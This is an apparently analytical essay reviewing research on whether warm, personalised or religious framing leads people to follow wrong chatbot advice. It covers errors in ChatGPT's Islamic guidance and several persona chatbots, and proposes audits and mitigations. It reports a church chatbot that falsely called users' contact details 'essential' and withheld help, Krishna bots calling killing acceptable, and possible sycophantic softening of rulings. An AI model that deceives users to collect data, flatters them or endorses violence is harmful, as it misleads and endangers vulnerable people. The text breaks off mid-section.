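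Whether people checked the answers depended mostly on the person, and warmth made no detectable difference. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who said they trusted chatbots more checked less and agreed with more wrong answers, although they reported their trust only after the task. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions with conflicting sources and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so a quick search could easily have turned up support for them.

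Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. This is closer to the worry about religious framing than a quiz is, because the adviser combined an appealing manner with bad financial advice. However, the finding concerns trust rather than whether people followed the advice.

### Tailoring arguments to someone's life

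The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues tested whether an assistant was more persuasive when it was warm, when it tailored its case to people's jobs, studies or hobbies, or when it did both. None of these made it more persuasive, as measured by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. Confidence fell about seven points less when the assistant was only warm or only tailored than when it was neutral and untailored. When it was both warm and tailored, confidence fell 3.6 points less, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.285).

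They offer several untested explanations. The contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra analogies added no information about the flood budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. Praise and personal references may also have looked like sales techniques. Religious framing could fail for the same reasons. A paragraph about stewardship would lengthen credit card advice without adding information about the interest, and a user might wonder why a chatbot is quoting scripture.

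Emotional trust did not make the assistant more persuasive either. Among participants who rated its competence equally, those who felt more emotional trust in it lost less confidence in the experts. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so it is unclear whether trust affected their confidence in the experts or the reverse. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a chatbot always becomes more persuasive when users feel closer to it.

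The cues did not detectably change decisions. Every group had an assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many of the people who turned against the budget would have done so just because someone asked again. But only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget later approved it, so the assistant's arguments probably explain most of the shift against the experts.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that a deeper form of tailoring did change decisions. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three anonymised drug companies, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned. For half the participants, it connected every reply to facts such as their work, age, income or household, and also drew on their answers to a values questionnaire. It might say, for instance, "you'd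 rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Separately, the researchers varied whether the AI matched its speaking style to the participant's personality.

Among participants who received arguments tailored to their circumstances and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. Their rankings also moved further towards the AI's, by the equivalent of one extra swap of two neighbouring companies for every four participants. Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

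Participants who received tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and said that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's shifted their ranking more towards the AI's, even though they judged its advice less correct. Exploratory analyses suggested that less experienced investors were more easily influenced.

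Tailoring changed how people ranked the companies in the experiment, but there is no sign that it changed how likely they were to invest in them. The gap in that likelihood between the AI's favourite company and its least favourite widened after the conversation by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 points without them. If the woman with the credit card ranked "keep the savings" above "pay off the card" after a tailored conversation, she might or might not act on that ranking.

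The profile did not include religion. But the method is closer to religious framing than analogies from a hobby are, because the AI tells people that a choice fits what they care about. A chatbot would do the same if it presented keeping one's savings as good stewardship. However, Rahman and colleagues chose companies for which any ranking was defensible and told the AI to use only the evidence on display. Their experiment therefore does not show whether tailoring would make people more likely to follow wrong advice when a fact, such as the 24% interest, counts against it.

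In a NerdWallet survey, nearly a third of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI said that it had hurt their finances. Respondents may have misjudged the cause, but many evidently act on a chatbot's financial advice.

### Moral and political advice

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people found ChatGPT's moral advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but were no more likely to follow it. The paper suggests that people follow advice because it relieves them of a difficult decision. If people often follow advice without weighing the reasons for it, changing those reasons from secular to religious may have little effect on whether they follow it.

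It also reports evidence that people find advice plausible because they have followed it. A study of religious framing that asked users how convincing they found a verse after they had decided could therefore mistake an effect of the decision for its cause. The paper shows deference to a chatbot but does not establish overreliance, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers.

Research on political persuasion has tested personalisation on a much larger scale, with conflicting results. Salvi and colleagues found that in short online debates, an AI given personal details about its opponent, such as age and education, changed people's agreement more often than human debaters did. But Yazan and colleagues cite a study of about 77,000 people in which personalisation was ineffective. According to Rahman and colleagues, large studies have found that how developers train and prompt a model matters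 more, and that relevant facts and evidence are central to persuasion.

These findings conflict less directly than they seem to. A personalised AI could beat human debaters because it writes quickly and knows many facts, whether or not the profile helps it. To find out what personalisation adds, researchers must compare the same AI with and without it. For example, after three experiments on political persuasion, Lin and colleagues, whose work Yazan and colleagues also describe, identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When they ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalisation, they found no significant difference between that group and the one with it.

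Yazan and colleagues cite two studies in which inaccurate claims could be as persuasive as accurate ones, so the importance of facts is not reassuring. If that also holds for personal advice, a chatbot that gave the woman five invented facts about credit scores might do her more harm than one that quoted Proverbs.

Tailored conversations can also lead people towards the truth. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which they reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. Studies of political opinions are also a poor guide to how people respond to wrong advice, because moving a few points on a scale about taxes is not a mistake that researchers can score, and people usually hold political opinions with more conviction than a view about which drug company to buy.

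### Why the results differ

The table lists the main comparisons. "No answer key" means that the researchers could not mark people's decisions as right or wrong.

| Experiment | Cue varied | Wrong advice included? | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | None, only the AI's accuracy | Yes | Correct answers | 15 points lower with a faulty AI than with no AI |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Neutral, peer or official voice | Yes | Whether workers would follow the advice | Wrong advice followed: 94% from a colleague's story, 55% neutral, 8% official |
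| Yazan and colleagues (factual quiz) | Warmth | Yes | Agreement and accuracy | More agreement with wrong answers, no detectable loss of accuracy |
| Yazan and colleagues (flood barrier) | Warmth, analogies from jobs and hobbies | No answer key | Approving a budget | None detected |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments fitted to circumstances and values | No answer key | Changing a ranking | 59% changed, against 35% without tailoring |
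| Rahman and colleagues | Style matched to personality | No answer key | Changing a ranking | No reliable effect |
| *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* | Reasons given or not | No answer key | Moral judgement | None found |
| Maier and colleagues | AI, human or no adviser | No answer key | Donation | None found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Personalised AI or human debater | No answer key | Agreement after a debate | AI changed it more often |
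| Study of about 77,000 people | Personalisation | No answer key | Political attitudes | Little or none |

One likely reason the effects differed is that the cues changed different things. A colleague's story made the advice to health workers appear to come from someone with local experience, and Rahman and colleagues gave people reasons that fitted their priorities. Both changes had large effects. Emojis, a matched personality and analogies from a hobby changed only the presentation and had small or uncertain effects. Two other studies that Yazan and colleagues cite fit this pattern. In one, people agreed with AI advice more often in two of three tasks when the explanations used their own criteria for the decision. In the other, people relied less on language models that used the speech of their own social group.

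Given the last result, religious vocabulary may not make a chatbot persuasive. A Muslim might find it false or presumptuous when a machine says "inshallah". But a chatbot could also tell him that scholars he respects recommend a particular loan, or that the loan suits someone who wants to avoid interest. The first claim gives the advice a source, and the second gives him a reason to take it. If the pattern in these experiments holds for religion, either claim would affect his decision more than a greeting would. They could mislead him in different ways, because the scholars may never have recommended the loan, while the loan may really avoid interest but still be too expensive.

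People's existing knowledge probably matters too. When the questions became harder, the health workers followed more wrong advice from the bot that described what most colleagues did (80%, up from 57%), while the rate for the neutral bot barely changed. The increase amounts to only a few answers, but earlier research that Yazan and colleagues cite also found that warmth increased acceptance of AI answers mainly when people were uncertain. Uncertainty may have mattered less in the flood-barrier experiment, because the city was fictional and nobody would be harmed by a bad decision.

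The choice of outcome measure can also hide an effect. Someone whose confidence in the experts drops from 80 to 73 may still approve their budget, so a yes-or-no decision would not show the change. A ranking of three companies can show smaller shifts. This might explain part of the gap between the results of the flood-barrier and stock experiments, but tailoring did not change people's ratings of how likely they were to invest, which were an even finer measure.

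Sample size limits what we can conclude about religion from any of these experiments, including those that found no effect. If people followed 40% of wrong answers in neutral wording and 50% in religious wording, researchers would need about 390 wrong answers in each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each participant judged several. Wadhwa and colleagues had between 25 and 36 for each voice. That was enough to detect the effect of a colleague's story, which was very large, but a study of that size would usually miss a ten-point rise.

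## Religious guidance from chatbots: errors, authority and exploitation

The experiments on wrong advice used questions with known answers, such as the price of a ball or the right age for a vaccine. When a believer asks a chatbot whether a prayer counts, the advice is about religion as well as phrased in religious language, and often only a trained scholar could tell whether it is right. Researchers have compared how users and scholars judge such answers, mostly for Islam, and users were no more critical of the answers scholars thought worst than of the others. Some developers have built chatbots that speak as priests or gods. A few of these have given alarming answers, but there is much less evidence about what users did afterwards.

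### Why religious errors are hard to see

The woman with the credit card can check her chatbot's financial advice by comparing 4% with 24%. If she asks what the Bible says about money, the chatbot might quote "God helps those who help themselves", which many people wrongly think is in the Bible. She could look it up in a minute, but she would first have to doubt a line that sounds like scripture, and language models are very good at producing such lines.

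Other claims take much longer to check. If a chatbot cites a hadith, a report of something Muhammad said or did, a reader has to find out whether the report is in the collection named, whether scholars consider it authentic, and whether jurists apply it to the question. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, note that trained scholars traditionally issue fatwas, or rulings, through a rigorous process within a school of Islamic law. A user who lacks that training and reads no Arabic has to rely on other people for almost every step of checking the chatbot's answer.

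A test of overreliance can use claims about what a religious text or school of thought says, because researchers can check whether they are true. A Catholic and a Baptist can both check whether a chatbot has correctly reported what the Catechism teaches about infant baptism, even if they disagree about whether to baptise a baby. Scholars may also reject a chatbot's claims about what God wants, but researchers can't mark these as errors because there is no standard for judging them that all traditions accept.

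Many mistakes fall between these two. A chatbot might give one school's ruling as though all Muslims agreed on it. The ruling is genuine, so a quick search will seem to confirm it, but Islam as a whole does not teach it. A model can also apply a genuine text to the wrong situation. Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University interviewed 28 religious leaders in the UK for an article that Asia Times republished. One of the leaders, a Methodist, worried about invented scripture and also thought that misapplied texts could have "really alarming consequences".

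### What users and scholars thought of the same answers

*Blind Faith?* (2025), by Sabriya Alam, Marwa Abdulhai and Niloufar Salehi, had 60 Muslim Americans ask ChatGPT religious questions and judge its answers. Four experts independently judged the same answers. All four had formal training in traditional Islamic scholarship, and some also had pastoral experience. Both groups rated qualities such as accuracy, trustworthiness, completeness and clarity, and said whether each answer needed improvement.

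According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Sabriya Alam*, people often recognised AI's limits in principle but still placed considerable trust in its religious advice, and often missed subtle errors that scholars readily spotted. Participants in the study also compared answers from AI and scholars without knowing which was which, and tended to prefer the AI's. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, puts this preference at 81.3%, a second-hand figure that needs caution. It attributes the preference to clarity, detail and emotional resonance. It also reports that the AI rarely cited sources while the scholars almost always did, so participants may have preferred answers that gave them fewer sources to check.

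The blind comparison suggests that an AI answer can appeal to believers without a cleric's name or appearance. It measured how much participants liked the text, so it does not show that they would follow a chatbot over their own imam.

*Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance* (Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper with full results, reanalysed the 60 ChatGPT answers by type of question. Experts sorted the questions into three groups. Neutral questions asked for information, such as what to do with a gift of forbidden food. Taboo questions were similar in tone but concerned stigmatised subjects such as sex or drugs. Vulnerable questions expressed distress or had serious personal stakes, such as one from somebody with urinary incontinence who asked whether God could still love them.

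| Type of question | Expert ratings that called the answer accurate | Answers that at least two experts flagged for improvement | Answers that the user flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92% | 8 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Taboo | 71% | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Vulnerable | 53% | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |

(The paper's text gives 18 neutral and 19 taboo questions, but its percentages and appendix fit only the reverse.)

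Experts flagged 20 answers to vulnerable questions and users flagged six, so at least 14 of the answers that experts flagged were not flagged by the person who asked. For neutral questions, that minimum is one. Experts flagged answers to vulnerable questions more often than answers to neutral ones, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.003 in an exact test on the counts). Users flagged answers to vulnerable questions least and rated them highest on every quality, but the gap in their flags is small enough to be chance, so the safer conclusion is that they didn't notice the decline in quality.

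The neutral and vulnerable questions came from different people, which may have affected the ratings. Eight of the 19 people with neutral questions had postgraduate degrees, compared with three of the 23 with vulnerable ones, so the neutral group may have been more critical readers. The experts sorted the questions only after rating the answers, so the labels could not influence their ratings, but remembering a bad answer could have influenced how they labelled the question.

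### Errors with consequences

Several of the errors affected religious practice. One user asked how to perform *istikhara*, a prayer for guidance before a decision, and ChatGPT supplied an Arabic text that merged two versions of the prayer mid-sentence. The user was pleased to get "such a good answer that I can recite and learn from". Another user asked about praying after the dawn prayer. ChatGPT did not mention that Islamic law forbids voluntary prayer while the sun is rising, and the user rated the answer accurate and thorough.

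In another case, a user had learned to wash seven times after contact with a dog's saliva, a belief the experts considered closer to the established rulings than ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT said to wash once and repeat the ablution that precedes prayer, and the user concluded that "my information before must have been wrong". This is the closest that Alam and colleagues come to documenting overreliance. The user lost an accurate belief and perhaps made later mistakes that the study did not record.

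A gentle tone seems to have hidden some mistakes. When a woman asked whether she could have an abortion without telling her husband, ChatGPT said abortion was permissible for any reason in the first 120 days. The experts said this was one school's position and that the answer ignored a husband's rights under Islamic law. The woman liked that the answer "wasn't pressuring and didn't shame me". Another user was comforted to read that wearing hijab was a personal choice on which scholars disagreed, but the experts said classical jurisprudence treats it as an obligation.

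These two cases also show how much an answer's grade depends on who marks it. The experts judged by traditional scholarship, and some Muslims would reject their view of hijab or of a husband's say over abortion. But the experts were still right that the answers misreported what classical jurists taught, and a reader who wanted to disagree with those jurists would need to know what they had said.

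Users did not always accept chatbots' answers. A chatbot told one user that a woman may lead a man in ritual prayer in certain cases, which the experts unanimously called misleading. The user suspected that the answer was wrong and asked a follow-up question, but received another inaccurate reply. Despite this suspicion, the exchange left the user "confused and shaken up".

All these answers were religious, with no secular version for comparison, so the study can't show whether religious language made the errors harder to notice. Believers did miss many of them, and the comments suggest that reassurance was part of the reason.

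### Whether distress makes the answers worse

Vulnerable questions may get worse answers because they are harder, or because distress in the prompt changes how the model responds. Alam and colleagues collected 264 questions from anonymous or throwaway Reddit accounts. To separate the two explanations, they wrote a neutral version of each of the 212 taboo or vulnerable questions, keeping the religious issue but removing the emotion and personal details. GPT-5 answered both versions.

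A language model instructed to judge as an orthodox Sunni scholar then graded the answers. On the original 60 answers, its judgments of which needed improvement had matched the experts' moderately well (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but matched the users' much less (0.06 to 0.19).

The grader preferred the answer to the neutral version in 138 of the 212 pairs. Removing the distress reduced the share of answers it flagged as needing improvement from 77% to 65%, so most of the problem remained. The reduction was greater for vulnerable questions than for taboo ones. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that warm models confirmed false beliefs more often when users expressed sadness.

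Two experts also compared answers to 66 of the Reddit questions without knowing how the prompts differed. They saw only a slight improvement, and in many cases they thought neither answer met an acceptable religious standard. The neutral versions were also easier in one respect. They left out the person's circumstances, which a scholar might need to give a sound ruling, so an answer couldn't be faulted for ignoring them.

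### Accuracy on scripture and religious law

Tests of models without users show more broadly how often such errors occur. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested how well models know Islamic law and reason about it, across differing legal traditions spanning 1,200 years, and reported how often they fabricated content.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| GPT-5 and Grok-4 | Under 25% |
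| Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B | About 27–38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B | Over 55% |

Developers have since released newer models, which may do better. At a rate of 19%, someone who asked five unrelated questions would have about a 65% chance of receiving at least one fabrication (1 − 0.81⁵). This assumes ordinary questions are as hard as those in the benchmark, but many are probably easier.

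The models fabricated little when connecting a case to a general legal maxim, although this was one of the more complex tasks. They fabricated more on moderately complex tasks that required accurate knowledge. A well-reasoned paragraph about legal principles could therefore easily lead a user to trust the citation beneath it too much.

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) was more reassuring, finding that leading systems answered 50 open-ended questions fairly accurately where scholars broadly agree, particularly on interpreting the Quran and on ethics. But their answers were prone to hallucinations, incomplete citations and inconsistent legal reasoning. Answers collected in the UK and Australia were usually similar in meaning but did not always give the same evidence. Users in the two countries who compared answers from the same model might mistake the agreement for independent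 confirmation.

Atif and colleagues tested whether models could give the ruling of a particular Sunni school. All the models did worse in Arabic, the language of the Quran and of classical Islamic law. GPT-4o was the most accurate, while Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, were better at abstaining when they lacked the correct answer. Abstention matters for overreliance because it leaves users fewer wrong answers to follow. Suppose one chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, while another answers 65 correctly, five wrongly, and declines the rest. A user who follows every answer will make four times as many mistakes with the first chatbot, even though it gets more questions right.

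Religious specialisation did not guarantee better answers either. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) compared GPT-4o with Ansari AI, an Islamic assistant, and Fanar on 50 prompts. GPT-4o scored 3.90 out of 5, Ansari AI 3.79 and Fanar 3.04. A separate side-by-side comparison preferred Ansari AI in 116 of 200 verdicts and GPT-4o in the other 84. AI agents did all the scoring, so the small gap between GPT-4o and Ansari AI means little. Fanar's weak citations are still a reason not to assume that a specialised system is knowledgeable.

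Other tests measure agreement with a tradition more than accuracy. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, IslamTrust, on which the best model aligned with consensus Sunni principles only 66.5% of the time. *FaithfulBench* (2026) tests whether AI counsel upholds or undermines the user's professed faith. A model could score low because it gets the religion wrong, or because it gets the religion right but gives advice that departs from it. The scores also don't show whether the model's advice about medicine or money is correct.

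Most of these measurements concern Islam and may not hold for other faiths. A model's training data may quote the King James Bible so often that the model rarely gets a famous verse wrong, yet it may still be unreliable on rabbinic law. Some Hindu users have noticed errors in images as well as text. In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), one participant was troubled by an AI picture that showed a deity as white-skinned when the canon describes the deity as dark.

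### Chatbots that speak as clergy or gods

A developer can build a religious chatbot, or "godbot", by instructing an existing language model to speak as a rabbi or as Krishna and giving it scripture or other religious texts to draw on. A single sentence in a system message can produce the voice, so users can infer almost nothing from it about how accurately the chatbot represents the texts.

Davis, Cotter and colleagues (2025), in *God(bots) and Authority*, searched the web and two app stores for religious and spiritual chatbots, combining "AI" or "AI chatbot" with 32 religious and spiritual keywords. Their preliminary findings describe three ways makers present these products: as assistants, which are tools for the user; as avatars, which embody a particular religious figure; and as "angels", which supposedly have access to higher knowledge. A product can combine these. Davis and colleagues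 expect the presentation to influence how much authority users grant a chatbot, but have not yet tested this on users.

An official voice made the health workers in Rajasthan less likely to follow wrong advice, but a god is a very different authority from a government department. Someone who doubts advice they believe comes from a god may feel that they have sinned, which is not a risk for a health worker who doubts a guideline.

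The best-known Christian case is Father Justin, an avatar launched in 2024 by Catholic Answers, a conservative advocacy group in California. Fenton and Shannahan describe how it wore a priest's clothing, heard confessions and offered absolution. Catholic Answers removed its priestly status after complaints about its answers, which reportedly included that babies could be baptised with Gatorade and that siblings could marry. It is now presented as a "lay theologian" and receives tens of thousands of questions a day. The baptism answer was a checkable error, because Catholic baptism requires water. By the Church's own standards, anyone who relied on the avatar's absolution would also have been misled, because only a priest can give it. There is no report of a baby being baptised with Gatorade, so the case shows a risk more clearly than a harm.

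Hindu chatbots have produced more dangerous answers. The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that several bots imitating Krishna consistently said it was acceptable to kill someone if it was one's dharma, or duty. Fenton and Shannahan tried Hindu chatbots and found that they sometimes justified violence in the same way. In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight in a battle, so a bot might be quoting a genuine passage to someone whose situation is nothing like Arjuna's. Asia Times does not connect these answers to any act of violence. Fenton also found many cases of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or others, but he doesn't say these chatbots were religious.

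Chatbots with a religious persona may also adjust their guidance to please the user. Hasan, in *Performing Religious Expertise*, systematically questioned Islamic chatbots such as Sheikh GPT and found that their guidance began strict but softened as the conversation went on. This could be sycophancy, in which case a user who keeps objecting to a ruling might eventually get the one he wanted, presented under a sheikh's name. It could also be good pastoral practice, since human scholars take account of people's circumstances too. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to test whether the guidance softens in response to relevant facts or to persistence alone.

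The company behind KhalsaGPT, a Sikh chatbot, stopped active work on it because it was concerned about inaccurate or inappropriate answers on sensitive religious matters. The Sikh governing body, the SGPC, has banned generative AI that depicts the Sikh gurus and scriptures. Matthew Harvey Sanders, the creator of Magisterium AI, aims for "radical fidelity" to Catholic teaching and decided to train a model from scratch after trying to adapt commercial ones. Fenton and Shannahan suggest that this may be a better way to build a religious chatbot. It might well reduce errors about doctrine, but they give no test of its accuracy, and one is needed because some specialised Islamic models have scored poorly.

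### Data collection, impersonation and fraud

The makers of the chatbots described so far may have meant well, but a religious voice can also benefit whoever runs the chatbot at the user's expense.

The Redeemed Christian Church of God claims almost nine million members worldwide. Fenton asked "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot on its website, for details of congregations in Coventry. The chatbot asked for his name, email address and phone number. When he declined, it insisted that collecting them was "essential", and when he asked for the congregations' details first, it refused again. It then took him through seven steps to being born again, led him in a prayer for salvation, and asked for his contact details a fourth time.

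The claim that these details were essential was false in any ordinary sense, since directing someone to a church doesn't require his phone number. Fenton never gave his details, so the case shows pressure but no resulting harm. The purpose seems to have been recruitment, which a church may regard as part of its mission. But an anxious person who had just prayed for salvation might find the request harder to refuse than a researcher did.

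People may also tell a religious chatbot things far more sensitive than a phone number. Zheng and colleagues note that people confess their moral failings to chatbots presented as spiritual guides or deities. A Catholic priest may not reveal what he hears in confession, whereas a company's obligations depend on its privacy policy and the law where it operates. An operator that keeps these conversations could hold a record of someone's faith, debts, marriage and guilt. One rabbi told Fenton and Shannahan that the code behind AI was designed to generate profit. This general criticism of the industry doesn't show that any particular religious app has misused a confession.

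AI can also imitate real clergy. Hidayah, Murfianti and colleagues, in *Sacred Symbols, Synthetic Lies*, analysed religious disinformation in Indonesia and found AI-generated material that simulated clerics' voices, fabricated sacred symbols and told emotional stories about the *umma*, the worldwide Muslim community. They argue that such material undermines the traditional ways Muslims verify religious claims. The study did not examine the audience, so it does not show how many people believed the material or what they did as a result.

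People who use a chatbot with a religious persona, such as Father Justin, can know that it is software and may discount its answers. Impersonation is different because the listener may not realize that she should be judging an AI. Someone who hears what sounds like her own imam brings years of trust in him to the message.

Affinity fraud exploits that trust. The fraudster uses real or pretended membership of the victims' group to get them to invest or hand over money. The pitch often comes from a respected member who sincerely believes in the scheme, so people who would question a stranger's figures accept a friend's recommendation. Victims may hesitate to report the fraud because they don't want to embarrass the congregation.

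A chatbot could make affinity fraud easier. A human fraudster usually has to spend time learning a community's habits, while a language model can adopt the vocabulary of many faiths and infer a user's beliefs from the conversation. It can also tailor its reasons to each person, an approach that shifted people's rankings of companies in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. But none of the cases here shows a chatbot carrying out affinity fraud, so the risk is inferred from what the technology can do.

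Mistakes and fraud can also look the same to the user. The chatbot that told the woman to keep her savings and make the minimum payment did so by mistake. If a card company had instructed it to give that advice, she would have read the same verse from Proverbs and lost the same $600 a year.

### The case for religious chatbots

People have good reasons to use these tools. Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, told Hyphen for *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025) that he would usually ask ChatGPT because it was quicker and he did "not want to pester a shaikh or an imam". ChatGPT had learned that he follows the Hanafi school and could tailor its answers to it. This personalisation is useful because the correct ruling for him can depend on his school. But if the chatbot gave him another school's ruling and called it Hanafi, the mistake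 would be hard to notice.

Hyphen adds that free AI tools are cheaper than a course and, for people who live where there are few Muslims, easier to reach than a scholar. The same applies to a Jewish student far from a synagogue or a night-shift worker who can't reach a priest at night. For them, the alternative to a chatbot's imperfect answer may be a random web page or no answer. None of the studies above compared chatbots with those alternatives.

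Privacy can matter as much as distance. One participant in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, a 31-year-old Hindu man, said he used AI "like a loophole" to ask religious questions without social judgement or ritual formality. Participants could find religious knowledge more approachable this way and still be unsure whether the answers were good. A woman who fears her community's reaction might never ask an imam about abortion, and the woman who asked a chatbot said she valued it partly because it did not shame her.

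The experts found ChatGPT least accurate on the questions that people most want to ask in private, with accuracy ratings barely better than even. If these users stopped asking chatbots, they would avoid those errors but might have nobody else to ask. Whether that is worse than getting a flawed answer depends on the question. A flawed answer about the wording of an optional prayer may do little damage, but one about ending a marriage could do serious harm.

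Many users seem aware of the danger. *A Human Centered Evaluation of AI Generated Guidance* surveyed 572 people about AI and religious guidance. They reported moderate use and low trust, said they often checked the answers, and preferred human experts. But the survey relied on self-reports, and the Muslim Americans in *Blind Faith?* also expressed doubts about AI before overlooking its mistakes.

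Some clergy accept this kind of limited use. In *Can Muslims Use ChatGPT for Fiqh Questions?*, Siddiqi (2026), an imam, writes that Muslims may ask ChatGPT about Islamic law if they treat it as a research and learning tool and not as a mufti, a scholar qualified to issue rulings. This condition is easiest to meet for someone who wants background before speaking to a scholar. Someone with nobody else to ask may have to treat the chatbot's answer as a ruling.

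## Ways to reduce reliance on wrong advice

A believer with nobody else to ask depends on the chatbot being right, or on noticing when it is wrong. Developers can reduce errors by checking whether a user's stated faith makes answers less accurate, and correcting the model if it does. To help users notice the remaining errors, designers have tried warnings, signs of uncertainty, links to sources and prompts to stop and think. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from medical and general-knowledge questions. None of the experiments below tested them on advice in religious language, so we can only infer their value there.

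### Auditing a model

An audit could compare a model's answers to the same factual question when the user states no faith and when the user names one of several faiths.

1. Write questions whose correct answers do not depend on the user's religion. Add a few whose answers should depend on it, such as whether a nasal flu vaccine suits a Muslim child, so that a model cannot pass by ignoring the user.
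2. Ask each question with no personal detail, then with one added sentence, such as "I'm a Christian", "I'm a Muslim" or "I'm a Hindu". Include an irrelevant detail too, such as "I'm a keen gardener", because some models become more agreeable when a prompt contains any extra text.
3. Repeat each version at least 20 times, each time in a new conversation, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
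4. Score correctness, expressed certainty and religious wording separately. Before grading correctness, cut each answer down to its recommendation and figures, so that a verse doesn't reveal the user's faith to the grader.
5. Flag every question on which correctness changes by more than chance would explain, and run the flagged versions again.
6. Repeat the audit with the faith in the chatbot's memory or in an operator's instructions instead of the user's message.

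*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the flag, calling an answer a personalisation-induced hallucination if the model's most likely answer is correct without the user's information and wrong with it. An auditor should also count the reverse, since personal information sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Tests of whether a model's answers are correct need to ask each question more than once, because a model may get the same sum right on one run and wrong on another. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked each model each question only once, but they were measuring mentions of religion, which informal trials suggested did not vary between runs.

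Suppose an auditor asks whether the woman with the credit card will have more money in a year if she pays off the card, or if she keeps her savings and makes the minimum payment. These are invented results for 20 runs of each version:

| Added detail | Correct answers | Average certainty (1–5) | Answers with religious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Gardener | 19 | 4.1 | 0 |
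| Christian | 11 | 4.4 | 16 |
| Muslim | 17 | 3.9 | 15 |
| Hindu | 19 | 4.0 | 14 |

The auditor would flag the Christian version. It produced eight fewer correct answers than the version with no detail, a difference that would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.008 in an exact test). Its answers also sounded more certain, so a user would have less warning of the errors. The Muslim version produced two fewer correct answers, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.6). The Hindu version used plenty of religious wording but was no less accurate, so an audit that scored only wording would have wrongly flagged it.

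An audit of 50 such questions would make 200 comparisons, and one or two of them might look this striking by chance, so the auditor should rerun whatever she flags. Twenty runs can also miss small changes. She would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90%. Running a model that often is cheap, but grading the answers takes time, and using a second model as the grader adds that model's errors.

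### Keeping the facts constant

If the audit finds a problem, the developer can change how the model learns or how it uses personal information when it answers.

Training against sycophancy would aim to remove the extra reward that agreeable answers can earn. A developer could add comparisons in which users with opposite beliefs ask the same factual question, and reward the same answer both times. The extra reward would fall to zero if agreeable answers were then preferred in only half of all comparisons between equally good answers. But raters would need to recognise false answers, including those mixed with unfamiliar theology. Overcorrecting could also produce a model that contradicts users who are right.

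Sun and colleagues leave the training alone and intervene while the model is answering. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let h(x) be the state for question x, and h(x, u) the state when the model also has information u about the user. The shift due to personalisation is:

v = h(x, u) − h(x)

They first find the layer at which the user's history most affects the model's chance of answering correctly. They then train a simple classifier to estimate from that layer whether the history is distorting a factual answer or supplying information needed to answer the question. In the strictest version, if the estimated risk passes a threshold, the system subtracts v and the model continues as though the history were absent. Otherwise, the personal information stays. Softer versions adjust how much influence it has.

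They tested this on 1,000 questions, half requiring a user's history and half having the same answer for everyone. Across three small open models, the method raised a combined score for both kinds of question by more than 50% on average. In a separate simulation, they had small language models play users who learned facts from larger ones. The simulated users were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model was personalised.

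That is good evidence that a user's personal history can distort a model's factual answers and that a developer can partly undo the distortion. The evidence is weaker for believers, because the histories weren't chosen for religion and the simulation involved no people. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, which most businesses that build religious chatbots on a commercial model don't have.

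Businesses that tailor advice to a user's faith could have the system answer the factual question without the user's profile, rewrite the answer in terms familiar to that faith, and then check that the recommendation and figures are unchanged. This takes extra computing time, and the first step must still include practical constraints, such as a refusal to pay interest or work on Saturdays. It also wouldn't stop users from relying on wrong answers, because the rewrite would repeat any error in the original in language they may find easier to trust.

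### Extending the audit to people

To find out whether religious framing affects how often people follow wrong advice, researchers need to vary the framing and the correctness of the advice independently. Each participant would see right and wrong advice, with some of each worded neutrally and some worded to match their faith, and would decide each time whether to follow it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared every answer in advance and independently varied whether it was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. The missing experiment on religious framing could use the same design, with religious framing in place of one of these features.

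The key result would be the interaction, which is how differently framing affects right and wrong advice:

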